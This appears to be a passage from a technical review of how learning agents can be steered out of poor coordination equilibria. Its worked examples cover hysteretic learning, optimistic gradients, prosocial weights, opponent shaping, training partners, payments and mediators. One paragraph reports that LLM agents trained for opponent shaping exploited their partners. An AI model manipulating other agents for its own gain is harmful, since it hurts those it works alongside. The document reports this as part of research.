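| Partner stays | True average reward for staying | Hysteretic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 13% | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 9.1 |

The threshold for staying falls from 60% to about 13%. The new pair values staying at 9.1 and learns to stay, while the settled pair values it at 3.4 and keeps exiting. Luck may occasionally raise one agent's estimate above 6, but when that agent then stays, its partner usually exits, and the estimate soon drops again.

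The ratio of the two rates determines how much the method can repair. With a bad-news rate below about 0.0035, the threshold drops under 5% and the settled pair recovers too. Larger groups need a more lopsided ratio. In an untrained group of five, all four of an agent's partners stay in only one round in 16. At rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the agent estimates the value of staying as 4.0, so it learns to exit.

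A lenient learner starts out forgiving and becomes stricter. In Palmer and colleagues' version, the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a temperature that falls each time the agent takes that action in that situation. With K = 2 and T = 1, it ignores 86% of disappointing results, and the staying threshold is about 17%. Once T has fallen to 0.1, it ignores only 18%, and the threshold is back up to 55%. A new pair therefore has to learn to stay while T is still high. To move a pair that has already settled on the poor equilibrium, the designer would have to reset T to about 1.7 or more.

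All these methods can overestimate an action that sometimes gets a lucky reward. If exit gives a reward of 12 or 0 with equal probability, its average is still 6, but a hysteretic learner with the rates above values it at 10.9. That is more than the 10 it gets from staying with a perfectly reliable partner. In the noisy climbing game, where the poor equilibrium gives 14 or 0, the same learner values that equilibrium at 12.7 and the best outcome at 11.

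Palmer and colleagues conclude that lenient learners are misled by lucky rewards if they stay forgiving, but fall back into relative overgeneralisation if they learn the true averages. Their method keeps a range of normal total rewards for each kind of behaviour and discards episodes whose total falls outside it. In their firefighting task, it consistently found the best joint behaviour, whether or not the rewards were random.

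Slower learning may help even when agents are not optimistic. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that two agents in a repeated stag hunt reached the better outcome when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes. The benefit of mistakes is surprising because mistakes favour exit in the exit game. This benefit may depend on the study's payoffs or learning rule.

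### Optimism in deep learning

Optimism works less well when a neural network estimates the values. Deep Q-learning already tends to overestimate them, and ignoring worse-than-expected results adds to the problem. When Zhao and colleagues tried hysteretic deep Q-learning in the cooking game Overcooked, the most optimistic setting gave the highest estimates and the worst performance.

They therefore applied optimism to policy gradients. Their method sets every negative advantage to zero, so training never directly discourages an action. In the exit game, a new pair's average reward is 5.5, so the advantage is 4.5 when both agents stay, 0.5 for an agent that exits and −5.5 for an agent that stays alone. With all three advantages counted, training pushes the pair towards exit. With the negative one set to zero, the rounds in which both stay outweigh the exits, and a single update with a step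 size of 1 raises each agent's probability of staying from 50% to 61%. When both agents are equally likely to stay, the tipping point is a probability of about 14%. The settled pair is below that, so it still moves towards exit, though much more slowly than before.

The optimistic method reached the best possible totals in the climbing game and in the penalty game at every penalty tested. Ordinary policy gradients did not, and two methods designed to improve exploration in general did no better. The optimistic method also beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 larger tasks and matched them on the rest. In one of the larger tasks, 17 agents jointly controlled a simulated humanoid and had to make it stand up.

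Discarding the bad rounds wastes data, and the method learned more slowly at first in the simulated robot tasks. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best policy is a resting point of their method, but this doesn't guarantee that agents will reach it. They acknowledge that the method can go wrong when rewards are random, and suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines optimism more formally. The agent evaluates its situation as if the team might behave better than it does now, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the imagined and actual behaviour. With a standard choice of penalty, the result is the earlier formula for risk-seeking agents, (1/β) log E[e^(βR)] with β above zero. At β = 0.5, an agent whose partner stays half the time in effect imagines a partner that stays 99.3%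 of the time. Staying with that imagined partner would be worth 9.93, and subtracting the penalty of 1.31 leaves a value of about 8.6. The agent prefers to stay once its partner stays more than about 13% of the time, almost the same threshold as in the hysteretic example.

By the same formula, staying is worth 0 at any β if the partner never stays, so optimism can't help once both agents are certain to exit. The paper proves that when every agent acts deterministically, the method's resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria, which still include "both exit".

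In a small grid world, optimistic agents spent most of their time at the best location, while agents that used ordinary averages gathered at a safer but worse one. The results are less persuasive in the other test, where two agents balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. The difference in consistency was clearer, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for the optimistic agents and 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

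### One agent that values its partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer change what an agent wants and leave its learning rule alone. A prosocial agent maximises

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

where w is the weight it gives to its partner. At w = 0.5 in the exit game, staying alone scores 3 instead of 0, because the partner still gets 6. Leaving a partner that stays scores 3 instead of 6. The prosocial agent's staying threshold is therefore 30%, and in general it is 0.6 × (1 − w).

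One such agent can be enough to lead a new pair to the better outcome. Suppose that one agent has w = 0.5, the other is selfish, and both use policy gradients with a step size of 1. After one update, the prosocial agent stays 62% of the time and the selfish agent only 44%. The selfish agent now does better by staying, because its partner stays more than 60% of the time. It is back above 50% after the third update, and both then learn to stay. The prosocial agent ends up with a payoff of 10 for itself, so making it prosocial is worthwhile even for a designer who cares only about that agent.

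Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-agent stag hunts of this kind, making either agent more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium. In their simulations, having one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as having two.

A settled pair is a harder case. If its partner stays 5% of the time, an agent prefers staying only when w is above about 0.92. That agent would stay alone and earn nothing in most rounds until its partner adapted. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with w close to 1 may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair. Their experiments use only w = 0 and w = 0.5. They also note that if the partner can't adapt enough, the agent does better to be selfish.

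The results for larger groups depend on who interacts with whom. When five agents were connected in a star, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group reached the better outcome. But a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a version of the minimum-effort game, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

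Whether one prosocial agent helps can also depend on what the agents experience while exploring. In one grid game, agents could pick young plants at once or wait for them to mature, which rewarded both agents. Agents acting randomly often reached mature plants by accident, so they could easily learn to wait, and one prosocial agent helped. In another game, a stag chased the nearer agent. That agent usually bumped into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. One prosocial agent made little difference there because the pair rarely experienced a successful hunt.

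Prosociality can't help in a common-payoff game such as the climbing game, because the agents' rewards are already identical. In a social dilemma, a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

An ordinary policy gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed during each update. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies a correction that accounts for how the agent's behaviour will affect its partner's next update.

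In the exit game, when an agent stays more often, its partner has a reason to stay more often too, which makes staying more rewarding for the agent. For a new pair, the ordinary slope is −0.25. If the agent looks one partner update ahead, with a step size of 1, this adds a correction of about 0.78 and makes the slope positive. For the settled pair, the ordinary slope is −0.26 and the correction is only about 0.0005, because a partner that almost never stays barely responds.

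Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that a modest correction enlarges the region around a chosen equilibrium from which learning is certain to reach it, but only if the correction pulls agents towards the equilibrium when they are nearby. A designer can't always guarantee that pull. A permanent correction also makes the agents settle slightly away from the equilibrium, so the researchers fade it out after the agents should have entered the right region, and ordinary learning takes them the rest of the way.

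Pairs of agents played a simple stag hunt from 441 combinations of initial behaviour. Ordinary policy gradients reached the better outcome from 27.0% of them, and the corrected version from 42.6%. The corrected version succeeded from every starting point where ordinary gradients had. A control with larger ordinary updates stayed at about 27%, so the gain didn't come from bigger steps. An alternative correction, in which the agent anticipated only its own future learning, had no effect. Stronger corrections did better, reaching 62.8% at the highest strength tested.

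The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In an Overcooked task, the agents that anticipated their partners' learning had the highest average return, 4.77 over 25 runs, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But the median was zero for both, and one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of the 4.77. When the researchers switched the correction off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs succeeded. The other neural tasks showed no clear benefit.

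An agent that can influence how its partner learns may also use that influence to exploit the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to do this in repeated games, and the influencing agent consistently outperformed the other. In one game, the partner's average payoff was 0.1, less than it would have received from mutual defection. An agent in the exit game has no such incentive, because it gains from its partner's staying only if it stays too.

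### Choosing who trains with whom

A training partner that doesn't learn can teach an agent to leave a poor equilibrium or to stay in it. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, illustrate the second, harmful case with a simple game in which two language models work on a question over several turns. In each turn, an agent either collaborates or works independently. Working independently earns a higher immediate reward, but if the agents collaborate enough between them, both receive a larger one.

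Park and colleagues first optimised one agent against a fixed partner that collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, in tasks of 10 and 20 turns. That agent tended to avoid collaboration. When they optimised both agents jointly, the agents collaborated far more. These results are calculations in a toy game, and the joint result is an equilibrium the researchers computed, not behaviour that language models learned.

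They also derive a threshold for a two-turn version. Collaborating is worthwhile if the partner collaborates with a probability of at least

(independent reward − collaborative reward)/(unlocked reward − independent reward)

This condition is right when the larger reward requires a contribution from each agent. If the three rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 1, the threshold is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, so an agent whose partner collaborates 70% of the time learns to work alone. When only the total amount of collaboration matters, a partner can also be too helpful, because the agent can leave the work to the partner.

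A fixed partner in the exit game helps if it stays more than 60% of the time and harms if it stays less. The frozen crewmate in the social deduction game helped because it did not share the others' habit. Joint learning is no safer in itself, since two selfish learners that start out staying 50% of the time lead each other to exit, while either would have learned to stay if paired with a fixed partner that stayed 70% of the time.

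This suggests that a designer could rescue a settled pair by separating the two agents and training each with a scripted partner that always stays. Even policy gradient learners that stay only 1% of the time would pass the threshold after a little over 30 updates. Once both agents are above it, the designer can reunite them, and they will keep each other there. Retraining only one agent would fail for the same reason as resetting only one.

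Park and colleagues also trained real language models together, mostly using one with 3.4 billion parameters. The models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Untrained models did not improve with more discussion, but the trained ones did, even in a subject they hadn't trained on. For example, after training on language inference, groups of three answered 72.0% of maths questions correctly in the third turn, while untrained groups answered 64.0% correctly. The trained models were no better at answering alone, so the gain came from how they used the discussion. These comparisons don't show whether training beside a fixed partner would have done worse.

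Earlier tasks can have the same effect as a bad partner. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a series of games, many of which rewarded defection, before a public goods game with punishment. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson that the players read before continuing. Their final payoffs were 27.4% lower than those of players without this preparation, and 62% of the reasoning examined showed what the researchers call learned pessimism.

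When bland advice such as "consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, the average payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1, above the 211.7 for players with no preparation. The models' weights never changed, so the pessimism came from the text in their prompts. Deleting a misleading lesson from a prompt is much easier than undoing thousands of updates to a network.

### Messages, payments and mediators

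A designer can also change the agents' environment instead of the agents themselves. The easiest change is to let them communicate. In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt, groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each model could send one word before choosing, the cooperation rate rose to 48.3%. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

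Talking helps less when interests conflict. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because other players exploited and punished those who promised to cooperate. When the multiplier was 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose. Four players shared the pot equally, so a multiplier of 4 returned each player's full contribution and removed the conflict.

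Payments can make staying safe, much as deposit insurance makes waiting safe. If the designer of the exit game pays 7 to any agent that stays alone, even a pair settled on exiting learns to stay, because staying now earns 7.15 on average. The payments stop once both agents stay. Larger payments can cost less in total because fewer are needed. An ordinary Q-learner that values staying at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 18 payments of 7 before it prefers staying, which cost 126. With payments of 10, it needs nine, which cost 90.

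*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that a mediator can use payments to steer a broad class of learners to a chosen equilibrium in games where everyone chooses once, at the same time, and that its average payment shrinks towards zero. In games with several moves, steering may be impossible if the mediator sees only the moves agents made and has a fixed budget per round. In the paper's example, a stag hunt, the mediator can't make hunting stag safe for the second player without also paying when both hunt stag, so the payments would never end.

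The mediator may know little about the agents. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), it must find out how they learn while steering them. In Yorulmaz and Başar's *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator doesn't know the agents' preferences and observes only final outcomes. Its average payment over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8) in the worst case, and at that rate halving the payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

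Another kind of mediator acts for the agents. In one part of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, agents propose mediators and vote on which to use. Each agent can then delegate its choice to the mediator, which picks an action according to how many agents have delegated. In the exit game, a suitable mediator would stay for both agents if both delegated and exit for an agent that delegated alone. Delegating would then earn 10 if both agents did it and 6, the same as exit, if only one did. If each agent in a pair settled on exit tried delegating 5% of the time, delegating would earn 6.2 on average, so even ordinary independent learners would gradually move to the better outcome.

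In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning to raise the total welfare of language models playing repeated games. The mediator had no access to the models' internals, and the researchers didn't adjust its reward for each game. It did better than either never intervening or always intervening, and it matched middling hand-written mediators. It learned to intervene mainly in games where the models had trouble coordinating on their own. However, it worked poorly when the players' prompts differed from those used in its training.

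### What the remedies require and risk

The remedies differ most when a partner really is unreliable. The table compares the remedies for the settled pair and for an agent whose partner stays 20% of the time and never changes. With that partner, a selfish ordinary learner would exit and earn 6.

| Remedy | What it requires | Settled pair | With the 20% partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic learning, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | The agent's own rewards | Keeps exiting | Stays and earns 2 |
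| One prosocial agent, w = 0.5 | The partner's rewards | Keeps exiting | Exits and earns 6 |
| Anticipating the partner's learning, one step ahead | The partner's strategy and learning rule | Keeps exiting | Exits and earns 6 |
| Separate training with a scripted partner | Control over both agents' training | Returns to staying | Learns to exit again and earns 6 |
| Payment of 7 for staying alone | Money, and a record of who stayed | Returns to staying | Stays and earns 7.6, mostly from the designer |
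| Mediator that acts for both agents | Authority to choose for agents that delegate | Returns to staying | Earns 6 |

Hysteretic learning is the easiest to implement because it uses only the agent's own rewards, but it does worst with the unreliable partner. The agent values staying at 7.1, so it keeps staying and earns only 2. A prosocial agent makes a similar but smaller mistake when its partner stays 40% of the time: it stays and earns 4. Apart from these losses, the better outcome is itself fragile, as seen in the dynamic stag hunt when a partner's behaviour became erratic.

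Optimistic policy gradients have the strongest evidence in large simulated tasks. Joint training has improved discussions among language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though those experiments didn't start from a poor equilibrium. Prosocial agents have worked in small grid games and a version of Pong. Anticipating a partner's learning has a clear benefit only in games small enough to map completely. The results on steering are mostly mathematical guarantees.

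Most experiments with learning agents start with untrained agents, so they measure how often a remedy prevents the poor outcome rather than how often it reverses it. Brandts and Cooper, by contrast, let groups fail first in their experiments with employees and then tried to rescue them. An equivalent test for learning agents would train a pair until both exit, apply the remedy, and record how often they return to staying and whether they keep staying after the remedy ends.
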